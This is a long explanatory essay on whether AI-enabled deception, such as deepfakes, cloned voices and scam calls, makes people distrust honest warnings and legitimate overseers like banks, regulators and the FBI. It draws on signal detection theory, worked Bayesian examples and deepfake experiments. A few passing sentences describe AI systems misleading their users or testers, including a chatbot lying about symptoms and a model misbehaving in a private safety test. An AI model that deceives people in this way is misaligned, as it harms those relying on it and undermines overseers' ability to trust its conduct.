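# Does deceptive AI make people distrust honest warnings and legitimate overseers?

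## What counts as indiscriminate distrust

Some people use AI to deceive others, with deepfakes (synthetic video, images or audio of real people), cloned voices and scam chatbots. Some AI systems also mislead the people who use or test them. Someone who has encountered either kind of deception may get better at telling honest sources from dishonest ones, or may trust everyone less, including a bank, a regulator or a researcher with a true warning.

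Suppose a fraudster uses AI to copy the voice of a woman's grandson, phones her, and talks her into sending money. A week after she discovers the fraud, her bank calls about an odd payment, and this call is genuine. According to *Scam calls*, a customer advice page from the British bank Halifax, the bank protects an account when it notices a problem and then contacts the customer. The number on her screen is little proof of who is calling because, as Which?'s *Is it really your bank calling?* explains, software for faking a caller's number is freely available. She can believe the caller, hang up and do nothing more, or hang up and dial 159, which Halifax offers its customers as a way to check.

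If she hangs up and forgets about it, an observer still learns very little. She may have grown wary of callers who sound like fraudsters, as the bank's clerk happened to. That would be calibrated suspicion, meaning distrust that falls on unreliable sources and mostly spares reliable ones. Or she may now hang up on everyone, which would be indiscriminate distrust, meaning distrust that rises for honest and dishonest sources alike. An observer can't tell the two apart from one call, but could from a few dozen if some were honest and some fraudulent.

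### Triggers and targets

Three different events can set off distrust, and discussions of the subject often run them together.

The teacher's distrust was triggered by learning that she had been deceived by AI, since a victim who never finds out has no new reason to doubt anyone. The teacher now knows from experience that good fakes exist and that she could not hear the difference.

Her neighbour has only read about voice cloning in a leaflet, so he has been warned about deceptive AI without hearing a fake or losing anything. He has learned how common fakes are, and perhaps some tips for spotting them. Help Net Security's *Fake FBI agents target people who already got scammed* (2026) reports that the FBI's advice includes looking for distorted hands, mismatched shadows and lag in voice calls. Tips like these might improve his judgement or only make him nervous.

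The remaining trigger is a claim that genuine evidence is fake, as when a politician dismisses an authentic recording as AI-generated. This can happen even if no AI has deceived anyone. If people believe the claim, the politician gains what scholars call the liar's dividend, the benefit of falsely calling genuine evidence fake.

Pfänder and Altay, in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a review of experiments on news, mention a version of each: floods of false stories, interventions against misinformation that also make people doubt true stories, and populist leaders who call quality journalism fake. These causes need largely different remedies. Better fraud control would help the teacher and a better leaflet would help her neighbour, but neither would do much to counter the politician.

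Distrust also has a target, and there are at least four possible ones. The teacher might distrust the system that deceived her, in this case the voice-cloning tool and whoever used it. She might distrust AI in general, including products that never misled anyone. She might doubt media and messages in general, so that any call, video or headline looks suspect. Or she might lose trust in human institutions such as banks, the police and regulators. Spillover is any change in trust towards people, systems or institutions that did not commit the deception.

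Evidence about trust in one of these objects does not settle the others, and trust in two of them can move in opposite directions. A man who catches a chatbot lying about his symptoms, for example, may go back to his doctor with more confidence. Pfänder and Altay pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants, but all of this evidence concerns how people rate news, so it does not show whether the teacher will take her bank's call. The form of the deception probably matters too. People can blame a fraudster who uses AI as a tool, but when a chatbot misleads its user unprompted, they have to blame the system or the company behind it, so their distrust may spread differently.

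### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory is a standard method in psychology for separating sharper judgement from general wariness. It applies wherever people must decide on imperfect evidence (Wixted, 2026, *Signal Detection Theory*). In this model, each incoming call leaves an impression somewhere on a line from "surely fake" to "surely genuine". Genuine calls land closer to the genuine end on average, but impressions vary because a real clerk can sound shifty and a good voice clone can sound perfect. Plotted along the line, the two kinds of call form overlapping bell curves. The listener picks a cut-off, called the criterion, and accepts every call above it.

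Two quantities then describe her. One is the distance between the curves, which is her ability to tell the calls apart. The other is the position of the cut-off, which is her general readiness to say yes. Nobody can observe either directly, but both follow from two rates that anyone can count: the hit rate H, the share of true items she accepts, and the false-alarm rate FA, the share of false items she accepts. (A "false alarm" in this sense is a fake that got through. In ordinary speech it is a warning that came to nothing, which is nearly the reverse.) Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, give the formulas:

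d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −[z(H) + z(FA)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. It turns 50% into 0, 60% into 0.253 and 80% into 0.842, while 40% and 20% become −0.253 and −0.842. The sensitivity d′ is zero for someone who cannot tell true from false at all, and it grows as the curves move apart. The response bias c is zero when the cut-off lies midway between the curves, positive when the person leans towards rejecting things, and negative when she leans towards accepting them.

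Suppose that before the fraud, the teacher accepts 80% of true items and 40% of false ones. Her d′ is 0.842 + 0.253, or about 1.10, and her c is about −0.29, which means she is slightly trusting.

| | True items accepted | False items accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 40% | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| After: indiscriminate distrust | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | +0.29 |
| After: calibrated suspicion | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 |

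She now accepts half as many fake calls, whether she has become indiscriminately distrustful or suspicious in a calibrated way. With indiscriminate distrust, she has raised her cut-off for believing any call, so she also rejects a quarter of the genuine calls she used to accept, and she is no better at telling the two apart. With calibrated suspicion, fake calls sound more fake to her than they used to, and she still accepts as many genuine calls as before.

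The value of c also rises in the calibrated case, from −0.29 to zero, although her cut-off need not have moved. The formula measures c from the midpoint between the curves, and that midpoint shifts when either curve does. A higher c is therefore not enough to show indiscriminate distrust without also checking d′ and what happened to the true items.

Real people will often become somewhat better at telling true from false and also somewhat more suspicious overall. If the teacher ended up accepting 70% of true items and 15% of false ones, her d′ would be 1.56 and her c +0.26. She would be a better judge than before but would believe honest callers less often.

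Indiscriminate distrust is sometimes justified, because the best cut-off depends on how common fakes are. When both kinds of error are equally harmful, setting c to the natural logarithm of the ratio of false to true items, divided by d′, produces the fewest errors. For the teacher, −0.29 is the right setting if about 58% of such calls are genuine, and +0.29 is right if only 42% are, so a large enough rise in fraud could justify the whole shift. *Cyber Scams Impersonating U.S. Officials Nearly Double in 2025* (FEDagent, 2026) reports that complaints to the FBI about people posing as government officials rose from 14,200 in 2023 to 32,500 in 2025, with AI-generated voice messages among the methods. These figures don't show what share of all calls are fake, so they can't be used to set the cut-off. Even a justified shift makes people disbelieve honest callers as often as an unjustified shift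 of the same size would.

Checking whether a call is real avoids this trade-off. The teacher can dial 159 to tell real calls from fake ones without judging by how they sound. Families can do the same for calls from a grandson by agreeing on a secret word, as the FBI (2025) suggests. A study that offers only "believe" and "reject" as answers would miss this checking or record it as distrust.

### Why trust questions and one-sided tests fall short

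Surveys usually ask something like "how much do you trust the media?" If we treat the answer roughly as the share of all items a person accepts, and half of what the teacher meets is true, her figure starts at 60%. It drops to 40% under indiscriminate distrust and to 50% under calibrated suspicion, so a fall in measured trust doesn't show which has happened. Her figure can also fall because the media got worse, even if she hasn't changed. With her original habits, she accepts 76% of items when nine-tenths are true, but only 60% when half are true.

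Tests that use only false items cannot distinguish calibrated suspicion from indiscriminate distrust. In the table, acceptance of fakes falls from 40% to 20% in both outcomes, so a researcher who showed people only fakes would report the same success for both. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) gives an example. Participants who watched a video about a manipulative technique were better at naming the technique in a statement that used it than people who had not seen the video. But every statement in the test was manipulative, so nobody knows whether the viewers would have started to see manipulation everywhere. A test that used only true items would miss the whole gain from calibrated suspicion.

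Even with both kinds of item, counting right answers can mislead. Gehle, Schemer and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill?*, note that two people can get the same score when one believes everything and the other believes nothing. The teacher, too, is right 70% of the time both before the fraud and after it if she becomes indiscriminately distrustful. Pfänder and Altay imagine two studies. In one, people accept 50% of true news and 20% of false news; in the other, they accept 80% and 50%. The gap is 30 points and d′ is 0.84 in both studies, but c is +0.42 in the first and −0.42 in the second. The first group mostly errs by doubting true stories and the second by believing false ones.

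Discernment is how well a person separates true items from false ones. Some researchers measure it as d′, and many others as the gap between the average rating of true items and the average rating of false ones. The gap is the weaker measure because it also depends on how people use the rating scale. Higham and colleagues give an example from marking essays. When Higham moved from Canada, where an average essay earned about 70%, to Britain, where 70% is a first-class mark, he had to lower his marks for a batch of essays even though his opinion of them had not changed. Higham and colleagues also modelled raters whose discernment stayed constant, using a seven-point scale. The gap was 1.00 when the raters spread their answers over the scale, 1.18 when they became stricter and 2.18 when they mostly answered 1 or 7. So the gap can widen after an intervention without any gain in discernment. They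 recommend the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one. AUC runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation, and it barely changed across their three cases.

### Honest warnings and legitimate overseers

Honest warnings are harder to identify than true news stories because a warning concerns something that may not happen. A warning is honest if its sender believes it and has reasonable grounds for it, whether or not the harm occurs. If the teacher's bank calls to warn her about a payment that turns out to be her own, the warning was still honest, but anyone who judges warnings by outcome alone will count it as fraudulent.

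A legitimate overseer is a person or body with a recognised mandate to check AI systems or to inform the public about them, such as a regulator, an outside evaluator or a safety team inside a company. The mandate does not guarantee that an overseer is competent or candid, so distrust of a particular overseer may be justified. A breach of trust is an integrity violation if people attribute it to dishonesty, and a competence violation if they attribute it to lack of skill. Trust repair is any attempt to restore trust afterwards, for example by apology, explanation, promise or changed conduct.

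The FBI is an overseer in this sense when it publishes notices about AI-generated video, and fraudsters have begun to impersonate it. Help Net Security describes deepfake clips in which a senior official urges people to file complaints on a fake version of the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) website, where the FBI takes reports of online fraud. The fake site collects their details. Some of the targets have already lost money to fraud.

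Since 2024, the real FBI has run Operation Level Up, which looks for people who are in the middle of a cryptocurrency scam and warns them. WMAR-2 News' *The FBI is calling* reports that Karen, a Baltimore-area victim, received one of these emails and thought the warning itself was the scam. She lost, by her own estimate, over $3 million. Her case shows what a rejected warning can cost, but it isn't evidence of how discovering a deception affects trust, since she did not yet know that anyone was deceiving her. Many others evidently did listen. The IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026) reports that the operation had notified almost 9,000 people by April 2026 and saved an estimated $562 million.

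The FBI's own advice shows how easily useful distrust can become indiscriminate. IC3 never makes first contact by phone, email or chat app, so people who remember this can reject a whole class of fakes without rejecting any honest caller. But Level Up agents, who also work for the FBI, email first and then phone. Someone who remembers the rule as "the FBI never contacts people" will delete the real warning along with the fakes.

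## Why theorists expect distrust to spread, and why some doubt it

In 2019 and 2020, before researchers had much data on how people react to deepfakes, a few lawyers and philosophers predicted that fakes would do much of their damage to people they never fooled, by making them doubt genuine recordings and perhaps one another. Critics reply that they misunderstand why people trusted recordings. Research on lying gives some support to both views.

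### The liar's dividend

Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by calling a genuine recording of himself fake. They expected deepfake technology to spread fast because it takes know-how rather than a scarce material like plutonium. As it spreads, the public hears that anyone can fake video and audio. Listeners then have a reason to believe the person's denial, since they can doubt a real recording on this ground as easily as a false one.

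The liar's dividend should therefore grow as public education succeeds. The teacher's neighbour, who learned about voice cloning from a leaflet, now also has a reason to dismiss an authentic recording of a politician he likes.

The argument depends on what people learn. If the leaflet taught the neighbour to tell cloned voices from real ones, it would not help a liar. Chesney and Citron assume that people mostly learn that fakes exist, and they were pessimistic about software detecting fakes for them. They quote the digital forensics expert Hany Farid, who thought conclusive detection was decades away.

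They also expect people to use the new doubt selectively. Someone who dislikes what a recording shows now has a respectable excuse to reject it, and will probably use that excuse less often on recordings that flatter their side. Unlike indiscriminate distrust, this would still let welcome falsehoods through, but it could be just as bad for an overseer whose warnings are usually unwelcome. Journalists may also hold back true stories for fear that the footage will turn out to be fake. A later section covers experiments on whether false denials work.

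### What recordings do for people who never watch them

Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, argues that fakes do harm by making recordings weaker evidence. In *Seeing is not believing*, Fallis points out that people don't have time to check everything, so they need some sources they can trust without much verification. Their own eyes are one such source, and video is often the next best thing when they can't be present. People trusted video partly because it was so expensive to fake. According to Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), Fallis thinks that once fakes are cheap, a video will prove no more than a drawing does.

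*The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (Fallis, 2020) makes the idea more precise using the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of information, in which a signal carries information about an event if receiving it changes the probability that the event happened. A video of a minister taking a bribe carries a lot of information when such videos almost never exist without a bribe. Convincing fakes raise the chance of seeing such a video when the minister is innocent, so a genuine video now carries less information, even for a viewer who has never seen a fake.

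This claim is about how much viewers ought to believe, and they may well go on believing as before. Harris notes in *Real Fakes* that fakes can do harm even if viewers' beliefs don't change. Besides spreading false beliefs and suppressing true ones, fakes can leave a person without good enough grounds for a true belief they still hold.

Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, predicts something more drastic. Most of what people know comes from what others tell them. Believing others is reasonable partly because a speaker who keeps getting things wrong becomes known as a liar or an idiot, and recordings help to catch such speakers. President Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, but he resigned within weeks of having to hand over a June 1972 tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry.

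Rini thinks the mere possibility of a recording matters even more than cases like Nixon's. A politician in a room full of smartphones has a reason to be truthful whether or not anyone is filming. Recordings so serve as a "backstop" for testimony, making people's word more reliable even when nobody plays a tape.

Rini expects deepfakes to weaken the backstop that recordings provide, through repeated public disputes over whether a recording is genuine. Eventually people will stop treating a recording as close to seeing the event themselves and will treat it as testimony, only as good as the reputation of whoever supplied it. On her account, speakers will then have less to fear from being recorded, so some will lie more. Distrust will therefore spread from recordings to people, and it will be partly deserved, because strangers' word will be less trustworthy than it is now.

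One objection is that people have known about Photoshop for decades without any such collapse. Rini replies that video grips people more than photographs do, and that software can produce enough false videos of an event to swamp the true one. It can also produce a second fake on request to back up the first. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager had grabbed a reporter, and argued that none of the hundred-odd cameras and reporters present had captured it. Reporters then found two videos from different angles, which settled the matter because nobody could have faked both so quickly, though that may no longer be a safe assumption.

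Her last reply is that people have relied on video to back up photographs all along, since those who doubt a photograph ask to see the video. I think this is the best of the four replies.

If video has helped sustain trust in photographs, the lack of widespread distrust after Photoshop is weak evidence about what will happen once people can fake video just as easily.

Rini calls her forecast speculative and somewhat vague. She also limits it to public events, since few people expect to be recorded at home. Many warnings therefore fall outside it. For example, when a safety engineer says that an AI model behaved badly in a private test, there was never a bystander's video to support the claim.

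### Belief as the default

Timothy Levine, who studies deception, argues in his truth-default theory that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, and that until then the idea of a lie doesn't even come to mind. His favourite example comes from psychology experiments in which a research assistant poses as another participant. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) reports that the real participants almost never suspect the assistant. People asked to spot lies get about 54% right, where guessing would give 50%. Levine's *When to believe lies* reports that they still lean towards believing, even when warned that some speakers will lie.

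Suspicion makes people worse at recognising truths and better at recognising lies, and in Levine's summary of the experiments the gains and losses roughly cancel. In signal detection terms, the listener raises her cut-off for believing a statement, while her ability to tell truths from lies (d′) stays about the same. So if discovering a deception triggers suspicion, Levine's theory predicts that people will believe honest speakers less often.

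It also predicts a limit to the damage. In his first experiment, Levine found that even highly suspicious participants believed more often than they doubted, and he has never seen the opposite in his own data. He once attributed this to lazy thinking. He now considers it a sensible habit, because most people are honest most of the time and communication would break down without it.

How indiscriminate the suspicion becomes depends a good deal on what evidence the listener has. Nearly everyone who judges by manner misjudges smooth liars and awkward honest people. People do much better when they can check facts, weigh motives and draw on what they already know, which is how they usually catch lies outside the laboratory.

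Some psychologists think distrust not only shifts the cut-off but also makes people worse at telling truths from lies. Mariëlle Stel and colleagues found that distrustful participants rated truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars, by 0.89 standard deviations in one study and 2.09 in another. They attributed this to false beliefs about body language. Levine objects that cues such as blinking and averted eyes are close to useless, so people who rely on them should do about as well as guessing, but these participants were consistently wrong. He suspects that the studies used too few speakers and happened to pick unusual ones. In *Response*, Stel and van Dijk (2021) stood by the finding that distrust made people less accurate about both truths and lies. Levine's argument is stronger, because people did slightly better than chance in hundreds of earlier results.

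A more serious difficulty is that people may not default to belief online. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites evidence that people rating news reject true items more often than they accept false ones. Levine could answer that asking people to rate whether something is true itself triggers suspicion. The evidence would then not show how people respond when nobody asks.

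### When disbelieving an honest warning is reasonable

A listener can lose faith in an honest source without making any mistake. An invented example shows how this can follow from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence.

Suppose hospitals use AI models for diagnosis, and one model in ten is dangerous. A regulator issues warnings for 90% of the dangerous models and, by honest error, for 5% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 90 dangerous ones and 45 safe ones receive warnings. A hospital manager who receives a warning should therefore raise the estimated chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to 67% (90 in 135).

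Now forgers begin writing to hospitals in the regulator's name. They warn about 90% of models, whether dangerous or safe. The manager can't tell the senders apart and thinks that, for any model, the sender is as likely to be a forger as the regulator. The 100 dangerous models still produce 90 warnings. But the 900 safe ones now produce about 428, because the regulator warns about 5% of its half and the forgers about 90% of theirs. The chance that a model is dangerous, given a warning, is 90 in 518, or about 17%.

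If *q* is the share of senders that the manager suspects of forgery, the general formula is:

P(danger | warning) = 0.09 / [0.09 + 0.9 × (0.05(1 − *q*) + 0.9*q*)]

| Suspected share of forgers | Belief in danger after a warning |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 29% | 25% |
| 50% | 17% |

The regulator is as accurate in the bottom row as in the top one. Belief falls most steeply when suspicion is low, dropping 24 points with the first 10% of suspicion and only about 26 more with the next 40%. Authentication can reverse most of this loss. If the regulator signs its messages in a way that forgers can rarely copy, and this cuts the suspected share to 1%, belief returns to 63%.

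Whether the manager should act on a warning depends on the costs. Suppose taking a model offline costs 1 unit and leaving a dangerous one running costs 4. Acting is then worthwhile only when the chance of danger exceeds 25%, so a manager who puts it at 17% is right to do nothing. Over 1,000 models, ignoring every warning costs 400 units, while obeying every warning costs about 558 because most of the warnings are forged. If managers could identify the regulator's warnings and obey only those, the cost would fall to about 288, so the forgeries cost the hospitals more than 110 units even though they fool nobody.

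The problem is worse when suspicion is exaggerated. Suppose forgers make up 1% of senders, but alarming news stories have convinced managers that the share is 50%. Ignoring every warning still leads to a loss of 400 units, while obeying them all would now lead to a loss of only about 183. Each manager acts sensibly given what she has heard, but patients suffer much of the resulting harm.

Real listeners usually have more to judge by than the message itself. Chesney and Citron describe how the Russian Internet Research Agency tried to start panics over an invented chemical disaster in Louisiana and an invented Ebola outbreak in Atlanta. Neither story spread far, because there was no evidence for it and the facts were easy to check. Outsiders would find it much harder to check a warning about a hidden fault in an AI model, so such a warning is closer to the hospital example.

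### Most messages are honest

Acerbi, Altay and Mercier argue that because misinformation is a small share of what most people read, helping people accept reliable news does more good than making them reject false news. By the same reasoning, an intervention that makes people doubt everything can easily do more harm than the falsehoods it stops would have done.

In the previous section, a general shift from accepting 80% of true items and 40% of false ones to accepting 60% and 20% did not change the teacher's score when half of all items were true. If 95% are true, the same shift lowers her correct judgments from 79% to 61%. Calibrated suspicion would raise them only to 80%. Even the mixed outcome, in which she became a better judge but also warier, would lower them to 71%.

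For the same reason, Levine's finding that the gains and losses from suspicion cancel out holds only when lies are about as common as truths, as they tend to be in experiments. Levine says trust is beneficial when people are mostly honest and being deceived does little harm, which he thinks is true of the great majority of human communication.

However, counting correct judgments treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Someone who believed every item would be right 95% of the time but would fall for every fraud. Out of 1,000 items, the teacher's general shift makes her reject 190 more true ones and 10 more false ones. The shift is worthwhile if believing a fake does more than 19 times as much harm as rejecting something genuine. That may well be true of phone calls that claim to be from a bank, since one fraud can empty an account, while a genuine clerk can ring again. Rejecting a warning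 about a real danger may do far more harm than making a clerk ring again.

The 95% figure is also an assumption about a particular channel. It may suit the news that most people read, but it doesn't suit unexpected calls from someone who claims to be a grandson in need of money.

Some philosophers would object to relying on low rates at all. A lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, yet many philosophers deny that its owner knows this before the draw, because it could easily have won. Matthews (2023), in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, argues that a theory of knowledge built to handle lotteries can't dismiss deepfakes just because they are rare. That may be right about knowledge, but the hospital manager has to decide whether to switch off a model, and she needs the probability to do that.

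### Trust in sources and practices

In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) gives the fullest reply to the pessimists. He argues that viewers have always relied on practices for making, editing and publishing recordings, just as someone reading a thermometer relies on the people who designed, calibrated and maintained it, even if she can't name any of them. He thinks Rini mistakenly assumes that, before deepfakes, video let viewers see an event without having to trust anyone. He quotes the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who observes that digital photographs are easy to alter, but people still trust news photographs because the profession punishes those who alter them.

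On this view, deceptive deepfakes add to the cheating already common in how people make and share recordings, such as misleading edits, slowed-down clips and old footage with a new caption. Recordings become somewhat less reliable, roughly as Fallis holds, but these practices do not collapse.

Habgood-Coote supports this with the history of photography. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs of supposed spirits, the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Two years later Eugène Appert staged Paris Commune atrocities with actors, pasted on the heads of real communards, and sold the montages as genuine. In 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that everybody faked. Around that time, American journalists were turning "fake" from a neutral trade term into an insult and building a professional identity around reporting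 facts. News photographers followed them, and after the 1930s manipulation became less common.

Trust can recover from a great deal of faking, which is strong evidence against any claim that deepfakes must destroy it. But the recovery took decades and depended on a profession whose members cared what their colleagues thought, and a fraudster with a cloned voice has no such colleagues. Habgood-Coote suggested building a similar norm against deepfakes, along with closing forums and taking down free tools, which might stop some people whom shame would not. He also argued that most deepfakes were still poor, citing clumsy videos of Presidents Zelensky and Putin from 2022. He allowed that this could change, but his argument about practices doesn't depend on deepfakes staying poor.

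*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing video to animal signals. Atencia-Linares argues that the threat to knowledge may be negligible even if deepfakes produce more false positives. An animal signal can persist despite some cheating, as long as receivers do better by responding to it than by ignoring it. The same is true in the hospital example, where warnings remain worth obeying until the suspected share of forgers passes about 29%.

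If trust rests on practices, the look of a message should matter less than who sent it and how that sender has behaved before. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, also doubts that technical quality is what makes a fake believable. One of Chesney and Citron's own cases supports this view. In 2018 someone altered a picture of Emma González, a survivor of the Parkland school shooting, tearing up a shooting target for a *Teen Vogue* video. The fake showed González tearing up the US Constitution. The damage stayed limited partly because the genuine image was easy to find at its original source and journalists were paying attention. However, the fake was also crude, and many people believed it anyway.

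Rini would probably say that this concedes her point. If viewers now ask who supplied a video before believing it, they are treating it as a kind of testimony, and they can no longer use it to overrule the people who supply it. Habgood-Coote answers that sources can check one another, so society may not need any single kind of evidence that overrides the rest.

That answer works better for some speakers than for others. A regulator with a long record can rely on its reputation, provided that listeners can tell its messages from forgeries. Impersonators have now made this a problem for the FBI. An unknown witness has no such reputation. Rini notes that smartphone videos of police brutality gave Black people in the United States a way to confront a public that disbelieved them. An AI company employee with a leaked recording is in a similar position. So Habgood-Coote could be right about established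 overseers and Rini about whistleblowers.

### Evidence that could separate the two sides

A fall in trust after people learn about deepfakes would fit almost every position here, including that of the perfectly rational hospital manager. A more useful test is for researchers to confirm who sent a message and measure how trust changes. A listener who doubts warnings because they might be forged should recover most of her belief once she knows the sender is real, just as the manager's belief rises from 17% to 63%. If she still doubts a regulator whose identity and good record are beyond question, distrust has spread as the pessimists fear. If she mainly doubts unknown senders, people are relying on sources, as the critics say.

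Researchers could test the liar's dividend by teaching a random half of their participants about deepfakes, then showing everyone a genuine recording along with a denial. If Chesney and Citron are right, the denial will work better on those who had the lesson. It would count against their argument if the lesson mainly helped people recognise the recording as genuine.

Rini's forecast is harder to test because it concerns speakers as well as listeners. It would gain support if public figures began to lie more about events that someone could have filmed, and if they got away with it more often. No single-session experiment can show that change, which might take years to appear. Testing the base-rate argument requires counting how many fakes people meet in their calls, news and official messages. An experiment in which half the items are fake can't supply that number, and it may make participants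 warier than they would be at home.

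## Experiments with deepfakes, false news and warnings about them

Most experiments on this question use news stories, because fact-checkers have already labelled many of them true or false. Some researchers show people a fake and then measure their trust, so participants are in roughly the same position as the teacher after her phone call. Others only warn people that fakes exist, as the leaflet warned her neighbour.

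### How people judge news before anyone warns them

People doubt a good deal of true news even before researchers warn them about anything. Pfänder and Altay measured this baseline in a meta-analysis (a pooling of results from many experiments) that included only studies with a neutral control group. On average, participants rated true news 1.12 standard deviations more accurate than false news. This figure is Cohen's d, which compares two averages and differs from d′. True news was rated more accurate in 298 of 303 comparisons, so people can usually tell the two apart when asked to.

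People also lean slightly towards doubt. Suppose they rate stories from 0 for false to 1 for true, and give true stories 0.60 on average and false ones 0.36. Their ratings are off by 0.40 for the true stories and 0.36 for the false ones, so they err slightly more on true news. Across all the studies, the difference between these two errors was 0.32 standard deviations, which is small. Among the 42,074 participants whose individual ratings were available, 59% leaned towards doubt and 35% towards belief.

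Whether participants lean towards belief or disbelief depends heavily on which stories researchers choose. Nearly all the experiments took their false stories from fact-checking sites, and these may be easier to reject than ordinary falsehoods. Three papers instead report experiments using headlines collected automatically as news outlets published them. Their 10,170 American participants were worse at telling true from false and leaned towards believing. The scepticism in the pooled figure may therefore partly reflect how researchers chose the stories.

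Politics affected people's doubt more than the average suggests. People were about equally good at judging news that suited their side and news that didn't, but they doubted the unwelcome news much more. The lean towards doubt was 0.58 for unwelcome stories and −0.20 for welcome ones, which is too close to zero to count as a lean in either direction. A regulator whose warning is bad news for a listener's favourite party or product may face similar doubt, although participants in these experiments didn't rate warnings.

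### What happens after people see a deepfake

In 2020, researchers at Loughborough University published the first experiment on whether political deepfakes deceive people. They used a BuzzFeed video in which a synthetic Barack Obama calls Donald Trump "a total and complete dipshit", before a split screen shows the comedian Jordan Peele supplying the voice. About a third of the 2,005 British participants saw only a four-second clip of the insult. Another third saw a 26-second clip, also without the split screen, and the rest saw the whole video. The researchers then asked everyone whether Obama had ever called Trump a dipshit.

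Hiding the split screen left more people unsure but did not fool more of them. About 35% of those who saw the shortest clip and 37% of those who saw the longer one answered "I don't know", compared with 27.5% of those who saw the full video, which showed Peele. About 15% of the shortest-clip group said yes, as did 16% of the longer-clip group and 17% of the full-video group.

The researchers then linked this uncertainty to lower trust in news on social media. The link is very weak, though people often cite the experiment for it. Participants who answered "I don't know" scored 0.175 points lower on a four-point trust scale, after adjusting for their earlier trust in such news. Since the cut clips raised the share of uncertain participants by only 8.5 percentage points, the loss of trust through uncertainty averages 0.015 points per viewer. The clips had no other detectable effect on trust.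 The researchers didn't assign anyone to be uncertain, so something else about the unsure participants may explain their lower trust. Everyone saw some version of the deepfake, so the experiment can't show the effect of seeing one compared with seeing none.

Most of those viewers had not yet learned that the clip was fake when they answered. *After Deception* (Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou, 2024) studied the reveal, when people learn that they have been deceived. The 951 German participants received either a real news item or a deepfake, as audio, ordinary video or 360-degree video, and rated the credibility of such media before and after the reveal. Credibility fell in all three formats among people who had received a deepfake but not in the control group, so answering the questions twice can't explain the drop. The experiment also affected people's confidence in their ability to tell real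 media from fake, even among those who had received only real material.

This is some of the best evidence that discovering a deception changes trust in more than the deceptive item. But it doesn't show that the change was indiscriminate, since people who think less of video in general could still judge the next ten clips more accurately, less accurately or as accurately as before.

Distrust can also spread to the person a deepfake imitates. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment with altered videos of Nancy Pelosi in the United States and the politician Sybrand Buma in the Netherlands. Viewers in both countries found the fakes far less believable than genuine footage, probably because the statements were so bizarre, but their opinion of the two politicians fell anyway. This is a clear case of spillover, since neither politician had deceived anybody.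 If regulators are affected in the same way, a deepfake could damage their reputation even if hardly anyone believes it.

Party loyalty affects which genuine recordings people reject. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025) reports that deepfakes were not uniquely deceptive, but that participants often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. Chesney and Citron expected this selective doubt. Although the paper was published in 2025, the researchers surveyed their 5,724 American respondents in the autumn of 2020, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. One of their two experiments placed an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren in a feed of real news, presenting it as video, audio, text or a comic sketch.

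In a newer experiment, *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Miotto, Priante and Li (2025) found that people generally consider news from reliable sources more credible and share it more, but that this advantage shrinks when a plausible deepfake appears nearby, especially if the platform has labelled the deepfake as one. The labels did not change how much people engaged with the deepfake itself, so in this case labelling hurt reliable news and did little to curb the fake. A smaller gap between reliable and other news is also worse than a general rise in suspicion, because it means that people are relying less on the reliability of the source, which is a useful cue.

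Findings about how well people detect deepfakes go out of date quickly. In 2020, a convincing face swap took skill and patience. TechBuzz News (2026) reports that a team at Utah Valley University replaced one researcher's face and voice with another's in a single weekend, using cheap or free software on a student's old laptop. The results were good enough to use in an experiment with 632 Americans. Better synthetic voices have also made fakes harder to detect. In experiments with political speeches, people had more trouble detecting deepfakes when the audio came from a modern speech generator than when an actor voiced the same videos. Detection rates from around 2020 are therefore out of date. Results about how people treat genuine clips have probably aged better, because genuine clips don't change as the technology improves.

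### Warnings that make people doubt real videos

The best-known experiments on deepfake warnings centre on one such clip. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) tested a short text placed directly above a video. The text said that computer scientists were increasingly worried about deepfakes, and that computers could now convincingly make people appear to say things they had never said. It did not say that the video below was fake.

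In the first study, 1,396 Americans watched an unknown politician, played by an actor, promise to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of it, and half of each group saw the warning. They then rated their agreement that the video was a deepfake on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3. The warning raised agreement by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real recording. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the warning helped people tell the deepfake from the real recording.

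In the second study, 1,925 participants who knew that Mitt Romney was a Republican watched a real clip from a 2002 debate in which he promised to protect "a woman's right to choose". The warning raised suspicion by 0.26 points. Of the viewers who read it, 34.6% thought the clip was a deepfake, compared with 24.2% of those who did not. Those who read the warning were also 14.1 percentage points less likely to agree that Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion.

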